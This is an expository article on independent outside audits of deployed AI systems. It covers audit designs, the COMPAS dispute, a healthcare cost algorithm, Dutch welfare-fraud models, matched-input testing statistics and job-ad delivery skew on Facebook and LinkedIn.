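# Auditing deployed AI systems from outside: methods, targets and limits

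## What an outside audit is and what it tries to show

An outside audit is a systematic test of a deployed AI system against a stated standard, carried out by people independent of its maker. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have audited search engines, advertising platforms, hiring software, facial recognition and chatbots. Most auditors have black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the system and see its outputs, but not its code, its training data or the company's internal records. The practice grew out of field experiments on racial discrimination in housing and employment, and researchers began applying it to software around 2010.

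In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, published a study of whether the advertisements beside a Google search depend on the race that a person's name suggests. She searched for 2,184 racially associated names, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022). Advertisements hinting at an arrest record appeared 25% more often with the Black-sounding names, according to teaching slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

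Sweeney's searches showed that arrest advertisements appeared more often with Black-sounding names, but not why. Google might have aimed the advertisements at those names, or people searching for those names might have clicked on arrest advertisements more often, so that the system learned to show more of them. The search page would look the same either way. The searches also could not show whether anybody was harmed. That would require knowing who was searching (an employer, a landlord, a curious neighbour), whether they noticed the advertisement and believed it, and whether they then turned away the person they had looked up. More searches of the same kind would not have helped.

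### Terms

An outside audit is independent, examines a deployed system and judges it against a stated standard. Independence excludes the tests that companies run on their own products, which *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) calls first-party audits. The paper follows Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who separate first-, second- and third-party audits; outside audits are third-party. The system must be deployed, not an unreleased version tested in a laboratory, because many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out. The standard may be a law, a statistical benchmark or a company's own promise. For example, Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, judged police use of facial recognition largely against three British statutes on human rights, equality and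 data protection.

In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, gives the common definition as a systematic assessment of an algorithm's negative impacts on people's rights and interests. Most audits fall short of that definition because they measure outputs, from which the impacts must be inferred.

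A predictive system scores, classifies or ranks people or content, for example by estimating a person's risk of reoffending, ordering search results or choosing which users see a job advertisement. A generative system produces new text, images or other content in reply to a request. Scores and rankings have a fixed form, so an auditor can compare two of them with simple arithmetic. A chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, so someone has to judge the answers before counting them. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, add that no set of standards written in advance could cover even most of the harms generative systems might cause.

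A disparity is a measured difference in outputs or errors between groups. It is not by itself proof of harm.

### From housing testers to algorithm audits

Vecchione and colleagues trace the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations worked with researchers to document discrimination. Civil rights statutes did not yet exist, so the groups needed evidence to persuade people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits of landlords and estate agents. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how two testers who are closely alike but differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers record how the landlord treats each of them. A difference that persists over many pairs is stronger evidence of discrimination than a difference in one pair, which may arise because the landlord was busy or the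 flat had already been let.

Two testers never match completely, though, and those who expect discrimination may subtly produce it. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe the usual remedy, the correspondence test, in which researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four CVs in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements and found that applicants with Black-sounding names received markedly fewer callbacks.

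These audits gained control but measured only callbacks, not job offers. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 employment audits, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. It found substantial further discrimination after the callback. They call this the "thin slice" problem and expect it to apply to algorithms too, because a judge given a risk score or a manager given a carefully balanced list of candidates can reintroduce bias at the next stage.

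Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method to audit internet platforms. The housing audits had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. In search, however, Google's share reached 98% in some countries, so an audit of "search engines" was in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues therefore saw auditing a platform as closer to investigative reporting than to a survey, and they expected powerful companies to resist being audited.

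Sandvig and colleagues sketched five audit designs. In the first, a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and inspect it. US regulators set a precedent in 1984, when they ordered the operators of airline reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, with the weights, to anyone who asked. American Airlines had built its system, SABRE, to favour its own flights on travel agents' screens. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would work for the big platforms, because companies guard their code as a trade secret, spammers would exploit it if it came out, and reading it may not settle what it does. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did.

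In a user survey, also called a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or ask them to share their searches and results. This doesn't interfere with the platform. But the researchers don't assign users to different conditions, so if poorer users report worse results, the survey can't establish why. Memory is also unreliable. In other survey research, self-reports on sensitive matters have shown error rates as high as 50%.

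In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and stores the results. A journalist at The Atlantic did this with Netflix web addresses and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.

The sock puppet audit most resembles the old paired test. Auditors create an account, control it with a program, and record what the platform shows it. They can give the account any trait they like, including some that real users hesitate to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. The drawback is that they have to put false data into a working platform. A crowdsourced audit instead uses people, hired or volunteer, who carry out set tasks such as running the same search from different countries. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, partly because American computer-crime law seemed likely to cover a program that imitates a user but not a person paid to do the same tasks.

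The five designs classify audits by how the auditor gets the data, regardless of whether the auditor deliberately varied anything. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) classifies Sweeney's study as a scraping audit, although Sweeney deliberately varied the names. By the same logic, a researcher who sends a chatbot thousands of prompts through its API (the interface that lets software query the model) is running a scraping audit, even if the prompts differ only in a name.

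### What auditors have looked for

In a review of early work, up to 2020, Bandy screened about 500 database records and 36 papers from other sources, kept 62 studies, and sorted them by the main problem each examined.

| Problem | What Bandy means by it | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Presenting media in a way that distorts or obscures reality | 29 |
| Discrimination | Treating or affecting people differently by race, gender, age, location or class | 21 |
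| Misjudgement | Wrong predictions or classifications | 7 |
| Exploitation | Improper use of personal information or of other people's content | 5 |

Search engines were the target in 25 of the studies and advertising in 12. Some of the largest disparities were in facial analysis, where Face++, a commercial system, made errors on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Audits of search and news recommendation mostly did not find the "echo chambers" that scholars had feared, but they did find concentration, with three outlets supplying 45% of the "Trending Stories" in Apple News. One audit of exploitation showed that Facebook let advertisers target people "interested in homosexuality". In an audit of misjudgement, 183 users reviewed what data companies believed about them and rated 40% of the attributes "not at all accurate".

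The review is now dated. It includes two studies of language software and none of a chatbot, and Bandy found little work on TikTok, Twitter or LinkedIn. The newer TikTok study still lists sock puppets and crowdsourcing as the main designs, and describes results as often hard to reproduce and soon out of date. Bandy counted behaviour as problematic if it caused harm or could cause it, so the total of 62 is not a count of cases in which someone was harmed. The total also excludes nine papers that studied how people experience a system and did not test the system itself.

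### Companies, models and applications

Generative systems make it harder to define what an audit covers, because one company often trains a model and many others build products on it. Mökander and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. A governance audit examines the model developer's procedures, division of responsibility and records of how it built the model. A model audit tests the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, for instance to find out how easily an attacker could extract private training data. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether it complies with the law and what effects it has over time.

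Outside audits are mostly application audits, since the application is what outsiders can reach. A governance audit needs documents and staff, so the company has to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes governance audits for the leading AI companies, with graded "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much a reader must take on trust. Those auditors would be independent too, but they would examine a company's safety and security practices more than its chatbot's answers to the public.

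A system can pass an audit at one level and fail at another. Vecchione and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and got 28 false matches with mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. A model audit at 99% and an application audit at the default could both be accurate and still give opposite results. Vecchione and colleagues prefer to test systems under actual conditions of use rather than ideal ones. That seems right for claims about harm, because the product affects people as its operators have set it up.

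### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

People are part of the conditions in which an AI system is used, and auditors who want to study those conditions often call their work sociotechnical. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the word to the Tavistock Institute, a group of British researchers who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output sharply, but it broke up the small, stable teams that the miners had built their work and pride around, and the slowdowns that followed cancelled the gains. The researchers concluded that they had to understand the machines and the miners' social life as one system. Chen and Metcalf complain that AI policy documents now use the term loosely or leave it undefined.

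In the broad sense, a sociotechnical audit examines a system's outputs and the people who use it or are affected by it. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly in *Sociotechnical Audits*. Their auditors first record what an algorithm delivers to users, then experiment on the users by changing what they see and measuring how their attitudes and behaviour shift. Lam and colleagues did this with online advertising. They argue that an audit of outputs alone cannot capture how people interpret those outputs or what they do next. They acknowledge that the method cannot be used everywhere, since no one could ethically have judges sentence real defendants under different risk scores.

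Radiya-Dixit used the word "audit" for a review of the institution around the software, in this case the police. She checked whether a force published an evaluation of bias before its trials, whether officers checked matches reliably, whether an independent ethics committee had oversight, and whether people harmed by the technology had any redress. An auditor can answer most of these questions without running any faces through the software. Two deployments by South Wales Police and one by London's Metropolitan Police all fell short of the audit's minimum standards.

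Radiya-Dixit also gives an example of how a low error rate for software can be misleading about its use in policing. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is seven in 10,000, or 0.07%. But officers act on the matches, and 70% of those are wrong.

### From output to harm

An AI system's output leads to harm in four steps: the system produces the output, people are exposed to it, they or a decision-maker respond to it, and people are harmed as a result. Evidence that one step happened does not establish that the next one did.

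Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial predictive platform called TalentClue to find candidates for vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022, using the agency's own records, which is far more than black-box access. TalentClue lists profiles that fit an analyst's search. Any registered candidate can be left off the list, and no record exists of who was. The analyst then draws up a shortlist without written criteria, and the employer interviews candidates and chooses. A candidate may end up with a job, a worse-paid job or no job.

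Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired. But for vacancies paying between €15,000 and €24,000, 7.43% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 9.45% of men. The ratio is 0.786, just under the 0.80 threshold that American guidelines use as a sign of adverse impact. The disparity appears at the stage where the analyst responds, but the data don't show how much of it is due to the analyst and how much to TalentClue, whose ranking rules the vendor keeps secret. The records also omit qualifications and experience, which might account for some of the gap. Because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions, the audit provides little evidence of how the gap affected the women concerned.

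The harm from a generative system often depends on someone believing its output. Mökander and colleagues cite scammers who used AI tools to imitate the voices of distressed relatives. A parent hears the cloned voice on the phone, believes it and sends money that the family has little hope of getting back. An auditor with black-box access can check whether a voice tool will copy someone who has not consented, but would need to ask the families or look at police and bank records to learn how many parents received such calls and how many paid.

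Some claims need less than the full path. Mökander and colleagues also mention QTCinderella, a streamer on the video site Twitch, whose likeness appeared in pornographic deepfakes on sale without her knowledge. She had a grievance whether or not any viewer thought the images were real. The law can shorten the path too. Several audits found that Facebook's tools let advertisers target job and housing advertisements in discriminatory ways. Lam and colleagues note that those audits did not examine how advertisers used the tools or how the advertisements affected people. But enabling such targeting was enough to violate US anti-discrimination law, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which had sponsored the housing audits of the 1970s, brought a lawsuit.

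## Audits of recorded decisions

Courts, hospitals and welfare offices that use predictive systems usually keep the scores, and other records often show what later happened to the people scored. An auditor who matches scores to outcomes can count how often the system was wrong, and about whom, without seeing the software.

Getting the records can take years. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for a series on welfare-fraud scoring. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam released a working model, and it released one crucial file by mistake. Court files are easier to obtain where open-records laws are strong. Some organisations cooperate. A hospital may give researchers its patient records, or a city may run journalists' tests on its own computers and send back the totals. None of these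 routes works if nobody kept the records, as with the candidates TalentClue left off its lists in Barcelona. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) say in *Can AI be Auditable?* that any effective audit requires available and traceable data and decisions.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known audit of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk score that the American company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells for use in criminal justice. After an arrest, staff complete a survey of more than 130 questions, and the software rates the defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants and published its method as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

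The reporters asked the county sheriff for two years of COMPAS scores and received them for 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. A random check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. A defendant counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, not counting traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. A score of 5 or more, which is "medium" or "high" on the COMPAS scale, counted as a prediction of reoffending. The reporters calculated the error rates of these predictions from 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

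| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups, because roughly six in ten flagged people of either race were arrested again. Overall accuracy was similar too. Other critics objected that a "medium" score should not count as a prediction of crime. But when the reporters counted only "high" scores, the gap in false positives grew, and Black defendants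 were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated "high".

### Why both sides could be right

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that the two findings follow from each other whenever one group has a higher base rate, meaning that a larger share of its members reoffend.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN. The system misses a share of them, the false negative rate (FNR), and correctly flags the rest, which is pN × (1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all flags that are correct, so every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend. N cancels out, leaving:

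FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The system correctly flags 325 of them and wrongly flags about 217 others, or 43% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The system correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags about 173 others, or 29% of the 600 who do not. Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders, but it is about 1.5 times as likely to flag a person who does not reoffend in the first group as in the second.

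Given base rates of 51% and 39%, Broward County's error rates had to differ by race as long as a flag was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, while holding PPV at the white level of 59%, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. The county could instead have used a different cut-off for each race, but then a flag would have meant different things for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova thinks separate cut-offs may be the better option in some cases.

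A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the software, but it can still matter a great deal to the people scored. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing rule under which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the range of penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If sentences ranged from zero to twelve months, the Broward figures imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would get about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. Differences in age, sex, criminal history and current charge account for part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before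 adjusting for these differences, and 1.7 times as high after.

The data also contained a mistake, which *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) pointed out three years later. The newsroom meant to leave out anyone it could not follow for two years, but it left out only those with no new arrest and kept 998 who had one. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake did not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who were not arrested again, and barely changed the false negative rates. But it lowered the share of flags that were correct to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

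So the original finding held up better after the correction than the company's defence did. In the corrected data, nearly half of the people COMPAS flagged were not arrested again, and the difference in reliability between the races was slightly larger. Northpointe had used the same data and missed the mistake. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had put the data online.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

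Better record-keeping cannot supply outcomes that the decisions themselves prevented. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released, so auditors cannot tell whether the score was right. Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and employers don't learn how the people they rejected would have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine whose outcomes anyone sees. Auditors can adjust for time in custody, as the COMPAS reporters did, but they cannot assume that released defendants were like detained ones, since a judge may have noticed something in court that is not in the file.

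Even for people who were free throughout, the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending had probably just not been caught. This would matter less if police caught offenders from every group at the same rate. Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 reoffend, but police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. An auditor would record base rates of 30% and 20% for groups that reoffended at the same rate. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as riskier, and an auditor who checked it against arrest records would find nothing wrong.

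### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Something similar happened in American health care, where researchers could check the score against a second measure. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for their patients above the 55th.

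The software predicted each patient's costs for the following year, with about equal accuracy for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average that year and white patients $34,059, so an auditor who had only the scores and the costs would have passed the software.

The hospital's medical records, however, showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile of the software's scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, and found that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with similar scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, probably because of barriers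 to getting care and worse treatment or lower trust once they got it. Software that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The researchers then simulated a programme that swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure assumes the hospital could rank people by their actual illness, which no prediction can do perfectly. A developer could have achieved a smaller improvement by changing what the model predicted. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions.

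Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores, the software's inputs, the quantity it was built to predict, and each patient's later health. Black-box access would have misled them because the software did not use race as an input. A tester who submitted two patients identical except for race would have seen no difference in their scores.

### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked. Lighthouse Reports obtained the source code and, after about a year of further requests, the trained model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found the training data, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts.

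The journalists could now use the model to score anyone, real or invented. It had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. When the journalists changed everyone's record to show poor Dutch language skills, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they changed it to show good ones. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man.

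The journalists in Rotterdam had the software, but the city withheld the results of past investigations, so they could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about migrants or mothers than about other people. It might have flagged these groups more because they broke the rules more often, which includes making honest mistakes in the paperwork. The COMPAS reporters were able to measure errors even though they never saw inside the software.

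There were still good reasons to distrust the model. About half of the cases in its training data involved a violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Many of the cases came from anonymous tips or from drives against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the model had learned from people who were already under suspicion. Age was its most important input, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Rotterdam suspended it in 2021 after criticism from government-backed auditors, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. The newsroom published its findings two years later.

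In 2019 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 inputs, leaving out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. It dropped some inputs at the council's request, but continued the experiment after the council asked it to stop.

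The city also let outsiders check the result. Privacy law kept it from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, although the results were substantively the same. For the original model they looked like this:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
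|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On three of the measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. Because these rates differ, as they did in the COMPAS data, no adjustment could have equalised every measure. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it regarded a needless investigation as the harm and wanted every group to bear it equally. That measure is also more practical because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged.

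The original model's largest disparity on this measure was by nationality. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city's data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, got wider.

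Between June and August 2023, the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

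Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

Amsterdam had also measured its caseworkers by the same standard as the model, which is unusual. They too made uneven mistakes, and were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause. When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Without the comparison between caseworkers and the model, an auditor could have shown that Smart Check was biased but not whether applicants would be better off without it.

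### From the score to the person

Recorded decisions usually bring an auditor one or two steps closer to observing harm than a test of outputs such as Sweeney's. The COMPAS reporters knew which real defendants had received each score and whom police later arrested, but they did not establish how judges used the scores. Barenstein says it is unclear how far judges rely on COMPAS when they set bail. He cites the economist Bo Cowgill, who compared defendants just above and just below the cut-offs between "low", "medium" and "high" and found evidence that the labels affected how judges treated them. These defendants are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in how judges treat them is probably due to the label.

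The health study got further because the hospital had recorded which patients joined the programme. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had simply followed the scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk, it would have been 26.9%. So the doctors could have corrected the software's bias but mostly did not. Obermeyer and colleagues did not count deaths among the patients left out of the programme. To link missing the programme to becoming sicker, they relied on earlier studies, from which they estimated that differences as large as those they saw in blood pressure and diabetes go with death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

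In the welfare cases, fewer steps separate an error from harm, because a needless investigation is itself a burden. Even so, the same error can be harmless or serious depending on how officials act on it. When Amsterdam first tested Smart Check on past applications, investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, and nothing happened to the applicants. During the pilot, a flag could lead to demands for bank statements, a summons or a home visit. Lighthouse Reports interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations in Rotterdam. Inspectors there reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and some recipients lost their benefits over small mistakes.

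## Tests that change one detail at a time

The journalists in Rotterdam ran a matched-input test when they compared the fraud model's flags for poor and good Dutch. In such a test, the auditor sends a system inputs that differ in one detail, such as a language score or a name, and compares the outputs. The auditor doesn't need to know which output was correct, so the method works even without records of what later happened to the people concerned. Black-box access is enough if the system answers requests from the public.

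The method comes from the paired housing tests, but it is easier to apply to software than to landlords. An auditor can send a language model the same CV twice, changing only the name, and if each request starts a new conversation, the first does not affect the second.

### What the test measures

A matched-input test estimates the average change in output when one detail changes and all else stays fixed. Take n inputs, and write Yᵢ(A) for the output when input i carries version A of the detail and Yᵢ(B) for the output when it carries version B. Then:

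average effect = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)]

Suppose an auditor sends each of 1,000 CVs to a hiring system twice, once under a name from list A and once under a name from list B. The system returns "interview" or "reject" each time. The two results match in 910 pairs. In 60 pairs only the A version gets an interview, and in 30 pairs only the B version does. The CVs get 30 more interviews under the A names than under the B names, a net gap of 3 percentage points.

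To find out whether chance could explain the gap, auditors often use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree. If the names made no difference, each of the 90 split pairs would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 600 tests. (A common correction subtracts 1 from the difference first, which gives 3.1.)

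The net gap can understate how much the name matters. In the example, the answer changed for 90 CVs, three times the net gap. If those changes had split 45 to 45, the gap would have been zero. Some of the changes may be noise, because language models can answer identical requests differently. An auditor can measure the noise by sending the same CV twice, unchanged.

Because the auditor changed only the name, a gap in output too large to be due to chance shows that the name caused it, at least for those CVs and instructions. The test doesn't show how often real applicants are affected, or whether recruiters follow the system's answer. Finding no gap doesn't show that a system is fair, since software can disadvantage a group without using the changed detail, as the American hospital software did.

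### When the detail cannot be swapped

Changing only the skin colour and gender of a person in a photograph produces an artificial image. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a related design, a balanced test set. They collected photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and ran them through three commercial products that classify a person's gender from their face.

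The products classified about 88% to 94% of the photographs correctly, but the errors fell mostly on darker-skinned women. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of them, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Existing test sets had contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so a high average score could hide failures of this size. The companies later released more accurate versions.

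A balanced test set compares error rates between groups of different people, so lighting, pose or camera quality could account for some of the disparity. In a matched-input test, these would be the same on both sides. Using official portraits reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Who sees a job advertisement

An advertisement reaches people on Facebook in two stages. First, the advertiser writes it, sets a budget and chooses an audience. Facebook then auctions each ad slot, and the winner depends on the bid and on Facebook's prediction of how the user will respond. Earlier audits had shown that advertisers could discriminate at the first stage. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) asked whether the second stage could skew the audience even when the advertiser did not. They signed up as advertisers, spent more than $8,500 and ran hundreds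 of advertisements, keeping the chosen audience the same within each comparison.

They began by changing only the daily budget, from $1 up to $50. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were more than 55% men, and the most expensive reached audiences that were less than 45% men. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so campaigns with small budgets lose those auctions.

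The researchers kept the budget fixed and changed the advertisement's content. An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% women. When the researchers removed the headline, text and image and put them back separately, the image accounted for most of the difference in the audience's gender makeup.

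The skew was there from the start of each run, which suggests that Facebook's software hadn't learned it from men clicking on bodybuilding more often. To check further, Ali and colleagues made images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still contained the picture. When they targeted all American adults, the audience was about 60% men for invisible images of things stereotypically of interest to men, and about 45% men for those stereotypically of interest to women. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly.

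Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race. So the researchers uploaded lists from North Carolina's public voter records, with white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, and inferred race from the location of each delivery. About 10% of deliveries fell outside those areas.

The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber work advertisements was 90% men and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier advertisements was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver advertisements was 75% Black. The Black share of the audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to more than 72%. These advertisements differed in wording, picture and link, so the results don't show which element mattered. The results also come from one team's advertisements, and another employer's advertisement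 for lumber work might reach different people.

Most matched-input tests measure only the system's output. Here Facebook's reports counted real users, so the researchers also measured exposure, the second of the four steps from output to harm. They did not learn who would have applied for the jobs or who got them.

### Qualification or skew

Facebook could have argued that it showed lumber jobs to the people most likely to be qualified for them. That defense might have worked in court, because American employment law allows advertisers to prefer qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to address this defense in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at companies or in industries with different gender makeups.

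| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women across jewellery shops) |

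Both advertisements in a pair ran at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget. If the platform considered only qualifications, the two should have reached similar shares of women. If its software had learned from who already does each job, the Instacart advertisement should have reached more women than the Domino's one.

The researchers ran each pair on three audiences in February 2021. On Facebook, the advertisement for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women in all nine runs. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant difference, and the ninth barely crossed the threshold. Nine tests at the usual 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the ninth run is weak evidence of a real difference. LinkedIn's result is less certain than Facebook's because the researchers had to infer gender from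 location there, and in one set of runs LinkedIn withheld the location for 31% to 44% of the times it showed an advertisement.

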